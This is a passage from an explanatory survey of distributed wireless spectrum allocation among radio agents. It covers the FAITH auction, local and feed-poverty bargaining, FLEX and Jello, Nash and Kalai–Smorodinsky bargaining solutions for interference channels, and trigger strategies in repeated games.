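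A central auctioneer could collect that information, but secondary users may have no trusted auctioneer within reach. *On Designing Distributed Auction Mechanisms for Wireless Spectrum Allocation*, by Yang, Peng and colleagues, presents two auctions that agents run among themselves. One is a distributed version of VCG, which finds the best set of winners, but its largest message grows exponentially with the number of other agents whose choices a bidder must consider. The other, FAITH, keeps messages manageable but does not guarantee the best result.

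In FAITH, each agent first broadcasts its bid and the number of channels it wants to the neighbours it conflicts with. It then waits until every neighbour with a higher bid has announced its choice, takes the first channel still free and broadcasts that choice. In an example from Yang and colleagues, four agents value a channel at 9, 8, 7 and 6, and two channels are available. Every pair conflicts except the agents at 8 and 7, which can therefore share a channel. The agent at 9 takes channel 1, the agents at 8 and 7 both take channel 2, and the agent at 6 gets none.

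In the second broadcast, each agent also reports which channel it would have taken if a given higher-bidding winner had been absent, and the winners use these reports to work out their prices. Without the agent at 9, the agents at 8 and 7 would have taken channel 1 and the agent at 6 would have taken channel 2. With both channels in use nearby, the agent at 9 would have lost if it had bid less than 6, so it pays 6. The agents at 8 and 7 pay nothing, because either one alone would keep the agent at 6 off channel 2. The agent at 7 can work this out without hearing from the agent at 8, since the reply from the agent at 6 already reflects the choice of the agent at 8.

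A winner thus pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won, whatever it actually bid. An agent can't gain by misstating a channel's value, because the only possible effects are overpaying or losing a channel that was worth its price. But it could still cheat by altering the messages it passes on or deliberately miscalculating. FAITH therefore needs a clearing service, which collects payments after the auction. Agents give the service all the messages they sent and received, it compares the two copies of each, and any mismatch brings a fine larger than cheating could earn. The service can be offline during the auction. Yang and colleagues assume that agents don't collude.

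FAITH needs four messages on each link between neighbours, two in each direction. The size of its largest message grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In simulations of 50 to 90 agents in small clusters, each wanting one channel, FAITH's winners valued their channels less in total than the winners in the VCG auction. The gap closed at about five channels, which was enough for every agent. In simulations of 300 agents, FAITH satisfied every agent with 9 channels when the agents were scattered at random and with 23 when they were crowded together.

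FAITH can lose a large amount of value, and Yang and colleagues can't put a limit on the loss. If there is only one channel, and an agent that bids 8 conflicts with ten others that bid 7 each and don't conflict with one another, FAITH sells the channel to the agent that bids 8. The total value is then 8, when 70 was possible. FAITH also assumes that all channels are equally good and open to every agent, which is rarely true near a primary user.

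In an extended version, agents can arrive and leave at any time. A newcomer broadcasts its bid, and if it finds no free channel, it can take the channel of a neighbour it outbids. A low bidder can therefore lose its channel while using it, whereas a buyer in the contract net keeps its channel for the agreed time.

### What the protocols cost

| Protocol | What an agent reveals | Messages | Central party |
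|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net (Mir and colleagues) | How much spectrum it wants and for how long, or the price it asks | 4 to 8 per agreement | None |
| Negotiation in rounds (Liu and colleagues) | Its estimate for one more channel each round | One per agent per round | None |
| Interference prices (Huang and colleagues) | How much interference hurts it on each channel | One per agent per price update | None |
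| FAITH (Yang and colleagues) | Its bid, the number of channels it wants and the channels it takes | Two per agent | Clearing service after the auction |

When ten agents can all hear one another, a single round of negotiation takes 10 messages and a FAITH auction takes 20. If each agent instead buys spectrum from a primary user through a contract net, the total is 40 to 80 messages. The number of messages isn't fixed with interference pricing, because agents keep announcing prices until their transmit powers settle, and start again whenever an agent moves.

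The contract net requires agents to reveal the least, but it doesn't deal with interference between buyers. Interference prices account for this interference in the most detail, but they are also the easiest to abuse because nobody checks them. FAITH is the only one of the four that can detect lies about who sent what, but it requires a clearing service that every agent has to trust.

Only Liu and colleagues subtract the time spent on messages from the time left for data. A device with a single radio can't transmit data while it listens to the control channel, so the results for the other three protocols are somewhat too favourable for such devices. All four protocols also assume that every agent understands the same message format, but independently built radios don't share one unless somebody defines it.

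## How can neighbours trade channels without disturbing the rest of the network?

In a crowded network, a deal between two agents can break a third agent's connection. If one agent moves to a new channel to make room for a neighbour, another neighbour may already be using that channel. That agent then has to move too, and the changes can spread through the network. A central planner can avoid this by recomputing every agent's channel after each change, but it needs fresh information from the whole network every time a device moves.

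*Resilient Spectrum Scheduling for Colocated Space Networks* (2026) describes a very simple form of local repair for space networks that operate close together. When two nodes on the same channel start to interfere, one of them switches to the lowest-numbered channel that none of its neighbours uses. No node in these networks has more than four neighbours, so five channels are always enough, and a repair takes the same small amount of computing however large the network is. The method removes conflicts, but it can't give more spectrum to an agent that has too little, and it fails when neighbours already occupy every channel.

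*Distributed Spectrum Allocation via Local Bargaining* (2005), by Lili Cao and Haitao Zheng, describes local bargaining, in which a few neighbours form a group and rearrange channels among themselves without affecting anyone outside the group.

### Fairness as a product

Cao and Zheng's agents try to maximise the sum of the logarithms of all users' throughputs, where throughput is the data a user gets through per second:

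maximise Σₙ log Tₙ

This is the same as maximising the product of the throughputs. The product is zero if any user has no throughput, so an assignment that gives every user some throughput is always better than one that doesn't. The logarithm also makes an extra channel worth more to a user with low throughput than to one with high throughput. Suppose all channels are equally good, one user has S of them and its neighbour has s. Moving one channel to the neighbour changes the product from S × s to (S − 1) × (s + 1), which is larger only if S is at least s + 2. Two neighbours with five and two channels therefore move to four and three, and stop there.

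Maximising total throughput would give a different result. It would be indifferent between five and two, four and three, or seven and none.

### One bargain, step by step

A bargain has four steps:

1. Request. An agent that wants more spectrum asks the neighbours it conflicts with to bargain.
2. Acknowledgement. Neighbours that are willing and free to bargain reply.
3. Group formation. The requester and the neighbours that replied form a group. DISABLE messages tell the agents around them not to start bargains of their own until this one is over.
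4. Exchange. The group works out a better assignment for its members, and they switch channels.

Two rules keep a group's trades from disturbing the rest of the network. A member may take a channel only if none of its neighbours outside the group is using it, and adjacent groups may not bargain at the same time, which is the reason for the DISABLE messages. Suppose four agents, W, X, Y and Z, stand in a row, and channel 7 is idle. If W and X bargained as one group while Y and Z bargained as another, X and Y could both find channel 7 idle, take it and collide.

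With both rules in force, nobody outside the group gains or loses anything. The network's total can be written as

Σ log T (members) + Σ log T (everyone else)

and a bargain changes only the first part. Any gain for the group is therefore an equal gain for the whole network, although no agent ever has to work out the network's total. It also follows that bargaining must end. Each bargain raises the total, and there are only so many ways to assign the channels.

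### Feed poverty

The smallest group is a pair of neighbours trading one to one, but pairs sometimes can't help the agent that needs it most. For example, in a chain of three agents, A–B–C, B conflicts with both A and C, but A and C don't conflict with each other. If there are three channels and A and C each use all three, B has none.

If B bargains with A alone, C is outside the group and uses all three channels, so the first rule bars B from taking any of them. B would still have no channels even if A gave up all of its own. The same happens if B bargains with C alone.

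Cao and Zheng's solution is "feed poverty" bargaining, in which all the neighbours of a poor agent join one group and give up the same channel. If A and C both leave channel 1, B can use it.

| Channels held by A, B and C | Product of throughputs | Channels in use, counting reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 |

The first such trade raises the product from 0 to 4. A second would lower it to 2, so bargaining stops with B on one channel, which is also the best possible assignment for this chain. This fairer assignment reduces the total from six to five, as the last column shows, because A and C could have used B's channel at the same time.

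A and C each lose a third of their spectrum in this trade and get nothing in return. The method assumes that agents accept such losses for the good of the network. A selfish agent would ignore B's request.

### The guaranteed minimum

Once no more feed-poverty trades are possible, every agent is certain to have at least

⌊ L / (d + 1) ⌋

channels, where L is the number of channels the agent can use, d is the number of neighbours it conflicts with, and the brackets mean rounding down. Cao and Zheng call this the poverty line. It is the share the agent would get if it divided its channels equally with all its neighbours. In the chain, B has two neighbours, so its minimum is ⌊3/3⌋ = 1, exactly what it gets. A and C have one neighbour each and a minimum of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, and they end up with two.

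The guarantee holds because an agent below its minimum can always find a channel that it would gain more from than its neighbours would lose. Neighbours that hold many channels lose little by giving one up, and neighbours that hold few can't block many channels. Suppose an agent has three neighbours and 12 channels to choose from, so its minimum is 3, but it has only 2. A third channel would multiply its throughput by 1.5. If its neighbours don't conflict with one another, each could hold all of the other 10 channels. Each would then drop from 10 to 9, which multiplies the product of the agents' throughputs by 0.9 three times. Overall, the product changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.73, or about 1.09, so the trade goes ahead. If the neighbours do conflict with one another, they have to divide the 10 channels, so at least one has 4 or more, and taking a channel from that one gives 1.5 × 0.75, or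 about 1.13. If the agent already has 3 channels, the same calculations give about 0.94 and 0.89, so it can't ask for a fourth.

For a secondary user, L counts only the channels left after protecting the primary users, so two agents with the same number of neighbours can have very different minimums. The formula also treats all channels as equally good, although two noisy channels that satisfy it may carry less data than one clean channel.

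If each agent has more usable channels (L) than conflicting neighbours (d), the minimum limits how far a bargained assignment can fall short of the best one for the whole network. Each agent's minimum is then at least 1 and more than L / (2(d + 1)), while no assignment could give it more than L. An agent with two conflicting neighbours therefore gets more than a sixth of the most it could get under any assignment.

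With fewer channels than that, the minimum is zero and the limit disappears. Suppose five agents stand in a row and there are two channels. The first four agents to settle hold these:

agent 1: channel 1; agent 2: channel 2; agent 3: none; agent 4: channel 1; agent 5: channel 2

Five agents in a row share two channels. Agent 3 can't transmit because agent 2 is using channel 2 and agent 4 is using channel 1. Agent 2 can't move to channel 1 because agent 1 is using it, and agent 4 can't move to channel 2 because agent 5 is using it. If either gave up its channel to agent 3, it would have none itself. No bargain agent 3 can make with its neighbours improves matters, so it stays silent, although all five could transmit if the channels alternated along the row. For that to happen, either agents 1 and 2 or agents 4 and 5 would have to swap channels first. Neither pair gains anything by swapping,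 and agent 3 can't arrange a swap because agents 1 and 5 aren't its neighbours and so can't join its group.

### What the bargaining costs

Cao and Zheng simulated 40 links sharing 30 channels over 100 time slots, with up to 6 nodes moving in each slot. They compared local bargaining with a scheme that, like the one by Peng and colleagues, knows the whole network and recolours its conflict graph from scratch. Bargaining was nearly as fair and needed at most about half as many messages, because agents started from the channels they already had and only those near a change had to communicate.

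When agents used the guaranteed minimum to decide whether to send a request, the number of messages fell by about another 10%. In the chain, for example, B has one channel after the first trade and could request a second, but the group would only find that the trade lowers the product. If B uses its guaranteed minimum of 1 to decide, it doesn't send the request.

The simulated network had plenty of channels. If every link can use all 30, a link's minimum drops to zero only when it has at least 30 conflicting neighbours out of a possible 39, so the simulation gives little evidence about the kind of scarcity that traps agent 3 in the row of five. The comparison scheme is also only an approximation, so results close to it aren't necessarily close to the best possible.

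Cao and Zheng's *On the Efficiency and Complexity of Distributed Spectrum Allocation* (2008) returns to the method and adds an upper limit on how long the bargaining takes to settle.

### Giving more to busier neighbours

The poverty line is based on the number of agents, but an access point with five users needs more spectrum than an access point with one. *Traffic-Aware Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2008) adapted local bargaining to this case in FLEX, a system for Wi-Fi access points that can use many channels at once. In the paper's example, three access points with five, three and one users all conflict with one another and must share nine channels. An equal division gives each access point three channels, or 0.6, 1 and 3 channels per user. Dividing the channels five, three and one gives every user one channel.

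FLEX gets there by counting each access point's logarithm once for every user it has:

maximise Σₙ tₙ log Sₙ

Here tₙ is the number of users at access point n, and Sₙ is its number of channels. The guarantee changes too. When bargaining ends,

Sₙ > tₙ × ( ⌊ M / (tₙ + Σₖ tₖ) ⌋ − 1 )

where M is the number of channels and the sum runs over the neighbours' users. If every access point has one user, this is the poverty line again. With several users, it can be much weaker than it looks. In the example, the access point with five users has a fair share of five channels, but the formula promises only more than 5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so one channel. With 90 channels instead of nine, it promises at least 46 where the fair share is 50. Dividing the band into many narrow channels therefore makes the guarantee far more useful.

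The messages resemble those of Cao and Zheng. An access point broadcasts a request, and each neighbour accepts, or refuses if it is already taking part in another bargain. Before accepting, a neighbour broadcasts a warning of how long others should keep quiet. If any neighbour refuses or fails to reply, the access point cancels the attempt and waits a random time before trying again. It doubles the range of waiting times after each failure.

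Yang, Cao and colleagues calculated that one bargain takes about 12 milliseconds when each access point has eight neighbours. In their simulations with 30 channels, a network of 400 access points that started with no channels settled in 7 to 15 seconds. The number of bargains grew in proportion to network size, but the time levelled off because bargains in different places could run in parallel. An established network adapted to changing traffic in about 2 to 6 seconds in most cases, and in about 8 when every access point's traffic changed. When traffic changed only in a central cluster, the bargaining stayed in that area. The network then took somewhat longer to adapt than when the same number of changes were spread out, because access points in the cluster kept having to wait for one another.

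A few seconds is fast enough for a lecture hall that fills up over several minutes, but far too slow for using the gaps between radar pulses or for a primary user that needs its channel back at once.

FLEX requires a separate control radio in each access point, with a range that matches the distance at which the data radios interfere. It also assumes that access points cooperate, which is reasonable on a company or city campus where one owner runs them all. The isolation of groups depends on the conflict graph, which ignores how interference from many transmitters adds up. A trade could therefore push a receiver several streets away over its interference limit, even though the graph doesn't connect it to any access point in the group.

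### Giving the channel to whoever uses it best

Neighbours can also settle a contested channel by comparing how much each would benefit from it. *Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs* (Didi and Cohen, 2025) uses a rule of this kind for cells that each take one channel. An assignment is stable if, whenever a cell would prefer another channel, a neighbour already using that channel gets a higher average data rate from it than the cell would. Cells can reach a stable assignment by sensing their surroundings or exchanging short messages with neighbours.

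A stable assignment is easier to compute than the one with the highest total rate, and Didi and Cohen cite earlier work in which stable assignments were also efficient. But a stable assignment can still be poor. Suppose neighbouring cells X and Y share two channels. X would get 5 Mbit/s on channel 1 and 1 Mbit/s on channel 2, while Y would get 6 and 5.5. Under the rule, Y takes channel 1 because 6 is more than 5, which leaves X with 1 Mbit/s and gives a total of 7. If Y took channel 2 instead, it would lose only 0.5 Mbit/s and the total would rise to 10.5. Cells bargaining to maximise the product of their rates would make that swap, because it raises the product from 6 to 27.5.

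The method also needs some coordination across the whole network. Cells don't know their rates in advance, so they have to sample the channels first. They can start dividing the channels only after every cell has signalled that it is ready.

### Following rules instead of talking

To avoid most of the messages, Zheng and Cao's *Device-Centric Spectrum Management* (2005) proposed that each device observe the interference around it and act alone under preset rules. They offered five rules that balance fairness and spectrum use against messages and computing in different ways. In their experiments, this approach cut communication by a factor of three to four compared with schemes in which devices collaborate, and still performed well.

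The chain illustrates what devices can lose by not communicating. Suppose each device takes idle channels, lowest number first, and stops at its guaranteed minimum. A and C both take channel 1, and B takes channel 2. Every device gets its minimum, but channel 3 stays empty and the product is 1 instead of 4. If devices can then take any idle channels, the result depends on who acts first. A and C could both add channel 3, which gives the same assignment as bargaining, or B could take it, which raises the product only to 2.

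A quota doesn't protect a device with many neighbours. Suppose there are ten channels, and a hub conflicts with four outer devices that don't conflict with one another. The hub's minimum is ⌊10/5⌋ = 2, but each outer device has only one neighbour and may take 5. If one of them picks channels 1 to 5 and another picks 6 to 10, the hub has no idle channel. With feed-poverty bargaining, the hub could ask all four to give up the same two channels and so get its minimum.

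Fixed rules have also worked on real hardware. In *Supporting Demanding Wireless Applications with Frequency-agile Radios*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2010) built Jello, a system for uses such as video streaming at home, and tested it on eight radios with no central controller and no control radio. Each radio listens across the whole band for the sharp edges that a transmission leaves in the frequency spectrum, which are easier to recognise than a particular signal strength. The sender and receiver compare what they hear, then take the smallest free block that fits their traffic. In the tests, this rule did better than taking the largest free block or the first one that fits.

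Over time, these separate choices break up the free spectrum. If 6 MHz is free in three pieces of 2 MHz, a video stream that needs 5 MHz in one block can't use it. Jello, a system by Yang, Hou and colleagues, deals with this in two ways. Pairs of radios occasionally move to other frequencies so that the gaps join up, and a stream can use several pieces at once. Each extra piece needs empty guard bands at its edges, so splitting a stream wastes some spectrum. Moving the radios limits this waste by keeping the number of pieces down. Jello reduced disruptions to the streams by up to a factor of eight.

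A radio that moves in Jello loses almost nothing by making room for others, whereas A and C in the chain have to give up capacity. Jello has no way for one radio to ask another to do that. It also assumes a band reserved for similar radios within a short distance of one another. Other devices, such as wireless microphones, may not show the same sharp edges, so a secondary user that had to protect them would need another way to detect them.

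## Which division of the spectrum should bargaining agents accept?

Cao and Zheng's agents accept trades that leave them worse off if the network gains. An agent that serves only its own user would accept a division only if it is better than what the agent gets if the negotiation fails. Many divisions usually pass that test, so the agents still have to pick one.

The standard answer comes from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, such as an employer and a labour union, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He assumed that both are rational and equally good at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences.

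The division two agents should accept depends on the disagreement point and on the set of outcomes they can reach together. Nash required this set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two available outcomes is also available. Radios can meet this condition by using one division of the band for part of the time and another for the rest.

### Four axioms and one solution

Nash's paper does not try to predict offers and counter-offers. It lists conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and proves that only one outcome meets them all. Leshem and Zehavi present the conditions as four axioms:

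1. Efficiency. No other available outcome is better for both agents.
2. Symmetry. Agents in identical positions get the same.
3. Linearity. The scale on which an agent measures its benefits doesn't affect the outcome. An agent can't get more spectrum by counting kilobits instead of megabits.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the agents would choose some outcome and a regulator then bans some of the others, they still choose it.

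The one outcome that satisfies all four is the Nash bargaining solution. If agent n gets the rate Rₙ under the agreement and dₙ without it, the solution is to

maximise (R₁ − d₁) × (R₂ − d₂) × … × (R_N − d_N)

over all outcomes that give every agent at least its dₙ.

To prove this for two agents, we use linearity to choose the scales so that the outcome with the highest product gives each agent a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would produce a product above 1. We can therefore enlarge the set of outcomes to a big square that treats both agents alike, with one side on the line where gains add up to 2. In this larger problem, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, the agents must also choose (1, 1) in the original problem.

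In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Each person's units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean Bill got the better deal.

### A strong radio and a weak one

Leshem and Zehavi (2007), in *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel*, apply Nash's solution to pairs of transmitters and receivers that interfere with one another. With selfish play as the disagreement point, the bargain gives each pair its own part of the band. On a band of width 1 with noise 1 and a direct gain of 1, a pair with power P and a share ρ of the band gets

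R = ρ log₂( 1 + P/ρ )

Etkin and colleagues' example of two unequal neighbouring systems is a good test. The strong system has power 10, the weak one has power 1, and both cross gains are 1.1, so selfish play gives the strong system 2.53 bits/s/Hz and the weak one 0.12.

The first step is to find the smallest share of the band that each system would accept. The strong system needs 61.5% to match its selfish rate, and the weak one needs 2%. Leshem and Zehavi prove that a bargain of this kind exists exactly when these shares total no more than the whole band. Here they total 63.5%, so the two systems bargain over the remaining 36.5%.

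The last step is to find the division with the highest product of gains:

| Strong system's share | Its gain | Weak system's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.118 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.192 |
| 83% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.196 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.164 |

With 83% of the band, the strong system gets a rate of 3.08, and the weak one gets 0.47, four times its selfish rate. Moving another 1% of the band to the weak system would raise its gain by about 4.3% and cut the strong system's gain by about the same percentage. The Nash solution always balances percentage gains and losses in this way.

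In an example from Leshem and Zehavi's *Bargaining Over the Interference Channel*, bargaining raises the weak system's rate by a larger factor than the strong system's. The stronger signal has 100 times the power of the noise and the weaker one 32 times, with relative cross gains of 0.4 into the strong receiver and 0.7 into the weak one. The strong system gets about two thirds of the band. Its rate rises to 1.6 times what it gets when both systems act selfishly, and the weak system's rate rises to four times its own selfish rate.

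Sometimes there is nothing to bargain over. Leshem and Zehavi show that no division of the band can help both systems if

P₁ + P₂ ≤ (1 − α − β) / (αβ)

where α and β are the relative cross gains. With both at 1/4, the limit is a total power of 8, or 4 each, the same threshold as in the symmetric example of selfish play. Unequal systems above the limit may still have no bargain, so they need the exact test with the smallest shares.

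### Other rules for the same pair

Several other rules could divide the band between the strong and the weak system. All the rates below are in bits/s/Hz:

| Rule | Strong system's share | Strong system's rate | Weak system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Both use the whole band | 2.53 | 0.12 |
| Highest total rate | 91% | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 83% | 3.08 | 0.47 |
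| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 83% | 3.07 | 0.48 |
| Highest product of rates | 61% | 2.51 | 0.72 |

The total rate is highest when each system's share is proportional to its power. Both systems would accept that division, but the strong one gets 78% of the combined gain. Maximizing the total rate also means valuing every bit equally. If the weak system carried alarm signals worth ten times as much per bit, the division that maximizes total value would change, but the Nash solution would stay the same.

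Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution. It gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain, which is the gain it would make at its ideal. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* defines this ideal as the most an agent can get while every agent still does at least as well as under disagreement. The strong system could gain at most 0.89 and the weak one 0.60. At a share of 82.7%, each gets 61% of its maximum gain.

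The two solutions are nearly the same here, but they respond differently to changes in the options. If a regulator caps each system's share at 90% of the band, the Nash solution stays at 83%, as the fourth axiom requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 80% because the cap reduces the strong system's best possible gain, even though neither solution had given it more than 90%.

Kalai and Smorodinsky pointed out that, oddly, an agent can end up worse off under the Nash solution when its options improve. Suppose A and B can each gain 7.5 Mbit/s, or either can gain 10 while the other gains nothing, or they can mix these outcomes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each agent 7.5. Better equipment then lets A gain 10 while B gains 7. Whatever A gains, B can now gain at least as much as before, yet the Nash solution cuts B's gain to 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises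 both agents to 7.7.

In this example, changing the starting point moves the division by about 22 percentage points, while switching between these two rules moves it by less than one. The division with the highest product of rates is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero, as if each system would get nothing without a deal. It gives the strong system slightly less than the 2.53 it gets by refusing, so the strong system would refuse. *Cooperative bargaining solution for efficient and fair spectrum management* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) also measures from zero, in a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. That version would give the strong system 60% of the band and a rate of 2.49, which it would also refuse.

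Etkin and colleagues fix the product rule by requiring that neither system fall below its selfish rate. The strong system then gets 61.5% of the band, exactly enough to match its selfish rate, and the weak system gets the whole benefit of the deal, reaching a rate of 0.71. The strong system gains nothing by agreeing, so it would refuse if negotiating lowered its rate even slightly.

If the systems can pay each other, Nash's solution is to pick the outcome with the highest total value and split the gain over having no agreement equally. If both systems value data equally, the strong one would use 91% of the band and pay the weak one the value of 0.26 bits/s/Hz. Each would then be 0.47 bits/s/Hz better off than without an agreement.

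### Dividing many frequency bins

Real channels aren't equally good at every frequency. Leshem and Zehavi divide the band into K narrow bins and let agents take turns in each. Agent n transmits in bin k for a fraction αₙ(k) of the time, and only one agent transmits there at any moment. Its total rate is

Rₙ = Σₖ αₙ(k) Rₙ(k)

where Rₙ(k) is its rate in bin k without interference. A regulator caps each agent's power in every bin. Under selfish play, therefore, every agent transmits at its cap everywhere.

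The caps can also protect the primary user, with a cap of zero in a closed bin. Only one bargaining agent uses a bin at a time, so interference from the group doesn't add up at the primary user's receiver. The caps still need a safety margin, because all the agents transmit at once if bargaining fails.

The resulting problem is convex. The rates are proportional to the time fractions, and the logarithm of the Nash product has a single peak over all possible schedules, so a computer that keeps improving the schedule can't get stuck at a second-best one. For two agents, there is always a best schedule in which they take turns in at most one bin and each of the other bins goes entirely to one agent.

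This leads to a fast method, which Leshem and Zehavi illustrate with six bins. Without an agreement, agent 1 gets a total rate of 15 and agent 2 gets 10.

| Bin | Agent 1's rate | Agent 2's rate | Ratio | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 2.33 | −1 | 58 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 1.80 | 17 | 48 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 22 | 43 | 0.51 |
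| 4 | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 32 | 28 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 9 | 19 | 0.47 | 41 | 9 | 4.56 |
| 6 | 3 | 19 | 0.16 | 44 | −10 | −4.40 |

The method first sorts the bins by the ratio of the two agents' rates, so that those best suited to agent 1 come first. For each row, it then calculates how much each agent would gain over selfish play if agent 1 took the bins down to that row and agent 2 took the rest. Among the rows where both agents gain, it selects the first in which the ratio of gains exceeds the ratio of rates. That row is bin 4, the only bin the agents may have to share.

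If agent 1 uses bin 4 for a fraction x of the time, the gains are 22 + 10x and 43 − 15x. At the Nash solution, the ratio of these gains must equal the ratio of the agents' rates in bin 4, which is 10 to 15, so x = 1/3. Agent 1 then gets a total rate of 40.3 and agent 2 gets 48. Giving bin 4 entirely to agent 2 would avoid taking turns and lower the product of gains by only 2%.

Sorting takes most of the computing time, so the time grows as K log₂ K for K bins. Doubling the number of bins slightly more than doubles the time.

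Leshem and Zehavi simulated two agents with 32 frequency bins and randomly fading channels. The wanted signal was on average 1,000 times as strong as the noise, and the average cross gain ranged from a tenth of the direct gain to equal to it. They drew 25 random channels for each combination of cross gains. The agent that benefited less from the bargain got 1.5 to 3.5 times its selfish rate, and the improvement was largest when interference was strongest. When all frequencies were equally good and the cross gains were 0.7, the agents' total rate reached 5.5 times the selfish total at the highest signal strength.

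These settings favour bargaining, because interference in the first simulation was at least about 100 times as strong as the noise. The rates also come from Shannon's formula and assume exact knowledge of every channel and no time spent on messages, so real radios would gain less. The method never lets two agents use a bin at the same time, even where they would barely disturb each other. Leshem and Zehavi call the problem of allowing both separate and simultaneous use very challenging, because it is no longer convex.

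### A bigger threat gets a bigger share

The strong system gets 83% of the band partly because it can do more damage. Etkin and colleagues' other unequal pair has the same powers but cross gains of 0.5 into the weak receiver and 10 into the strong one. The selfish rates there are 0.93 and 0.22. The efficient divisions are the same as before, since in both cases the two systems do best on separate frequencies. But the Nash solution gives the strong system only 62% of the band, with rates of about 2.55 and 0.71. The weak system's share more than doubles, although its own channel hasn't improved.

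Someone who wants spectrum to go where it is most useful could reasonably object that the rule rewards an agent for causing more interference, so a designer might choose a more powerful transmitter just to improve the agent's bargaining position. Nash's 1950 model also doesn't quite fit, because it assumes that neither side can affect the other without consent, and radios do that whenever they interfere. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats.

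Etkin and colleagues prove that a system that spreads its power evenly gets at least its full-spread rate, however the others use their power budgets, so no threat can push it below the disagreement point. A proposal that ignores the stronger system's threat can hurt the weaker one. If someone proposes the division with the highest product of rates to the first pair, the strong system refuses, and the weak one gets a rate of 0.12 when it could have had 0.47.

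A regulator could replace the selfish rates with guaranteed minimum rates, but Leshem and Zehavi warn that arbitrary minimums can make the problem impossible to solve. In the example, the weak system could reach a rate of only 1 even with the whole band to itself, so no division could guarantee it 1.1. A guarantee above an agent's selfish rate also needs somebody to enforce it, because the other side might do better by refusing.

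### What the agents have to know

Each agent needs every power budget, noise level and gain to compute the bargain. Etkin and colleagues propose that transmitters take turns sending a pilot, a test signal of known strength, while all the receivers measure it. Ten systems need ten turns to measure all 100 gains, which they then exchange over a control channel. With 32 bins, there are 3,200 gains to exchange, and they go out of date when an agent moves. Agents might also misreport them.

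Leshem and Zehavi propose replacing every rate in the calculation with its expected value and leaving the method otherwise unchanged. Agents then exchange only the statistics of their channels, such as their average strength and how much they vary. These statistics change much more slowly than the channels themselves, so agents can exchange them at a very low rate and need no central controller.

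An agreement based on averages beats selfish play on average but not necessarily at every moment. If all the bins have the same statistics, the ratios in the table are all equal, so sorting them doesn't help divide the bins. The agents still avoid interfering with each other, but they can't give each bin to the agent that can use it best at the time.

### Bargaining in larger groups

The problem stays convex with more than two agents, so a computer can still solve it. But all the agents must agree to one deal and supply information about every channel. Taking turns also becomes more common. If no two bins have the same ratio of rates for any pair of agents, N agents take turns on at most N(N − 1)/2 bins. The limit is 3 bins for three agents and 45 for ten, which is more than the 32 bins in the simulation. Giving each bin to a single agent may then no longer be close to the best solution.

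Finding the best division is much harder if agents can't take turns at all. Guan and colleagues let primary and secondary users in two neighbouring mobile networks divide narrow channels, each of which goes to one user or stays empty. With two users and 32 channels, there are 3³², or about 1.9 million billion, possible assignments. They say only an exhaustive search can find the best one, so they use an approximation. Primary users compete for channels first, and those that have what they need give up the rest. Secondary users then do the same with what remains. In simulations, more users got the rate they needed than under the plain Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or a rule that maximises the total rate. The method relies on a controller that passes information between the two networks and on primary users willing to help.

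Agents can also bargain in coalitions, smaller groups that make their own deals. An early scheme by Han, Ji and Liu combined coalitions with the Nash bargaining solution. Leshem and Zehavi object that it measured gains from an arbitrary minimum rate and could miss the best division even with two users.

The simplest coalition is a pair, which can use the fast sorting method and needs only its own channel measurements, as long as the other agents' transmissions stay fixed. But pairs can miss good deals. Suppose A, B and C hold channels 1, 2 and 3, and each gets 1 Mbit/s. A would get 10 Mbit/s on channel 2, as would B on channel 3 and C on channel 1. Primary users bar A from channel 3, B from channel 1 and C from channel 2. A would gain from B's channel but has nothing B can use, and the other two pairs have the same problem. If all three bargained together, they could rotate the channels and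 get 10 Mbit/s each.

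## Will selfish agents keep their agreement and report truthfully?

Two agents can agree on a division that both prefer to full spread, yet each can still gain by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. A regulator can't be relied on to catch cheating, because software-defined radios are hard to certify and easy to alter, as Etkin and colleagues point out. They therefore look for self-enforcing agreements, which each agent does better to keep than to break.

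Two networks in neighbouring flats may share a band for years. Etkin and colleagues model this as a repeated game, in which the same agents choose their power allocations in every round and remember what everyone did before. An agent values a rate R at R in this round, δR in the next, δ²R in the one after, and so on. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a δ close to 1. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, so an agent whose neighbour might leave has reason to be less patient.

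Like the one-shot game, the repeated game applies to secondary users as well as to users of unlicensed bands, as long as the power caps that protect the primary user stay in force during punishments.

### Keep the deal until somebody breaks it

Each agent starts with the power allocation it agreed to and keeps using it as long as all the others keep to theirs. If any agent breaks the agreement even once, all agents permanently switch to spreading their power over the whole band. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.

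Let C be an agent's rate under the agreement, D the most it can get in one round by cheating, and F its full-spread rate. Keeping the deal is worth C per round. Cheating brings D once and F in all later rounds, a weighted average of (1 − δ)D + δF. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − F)

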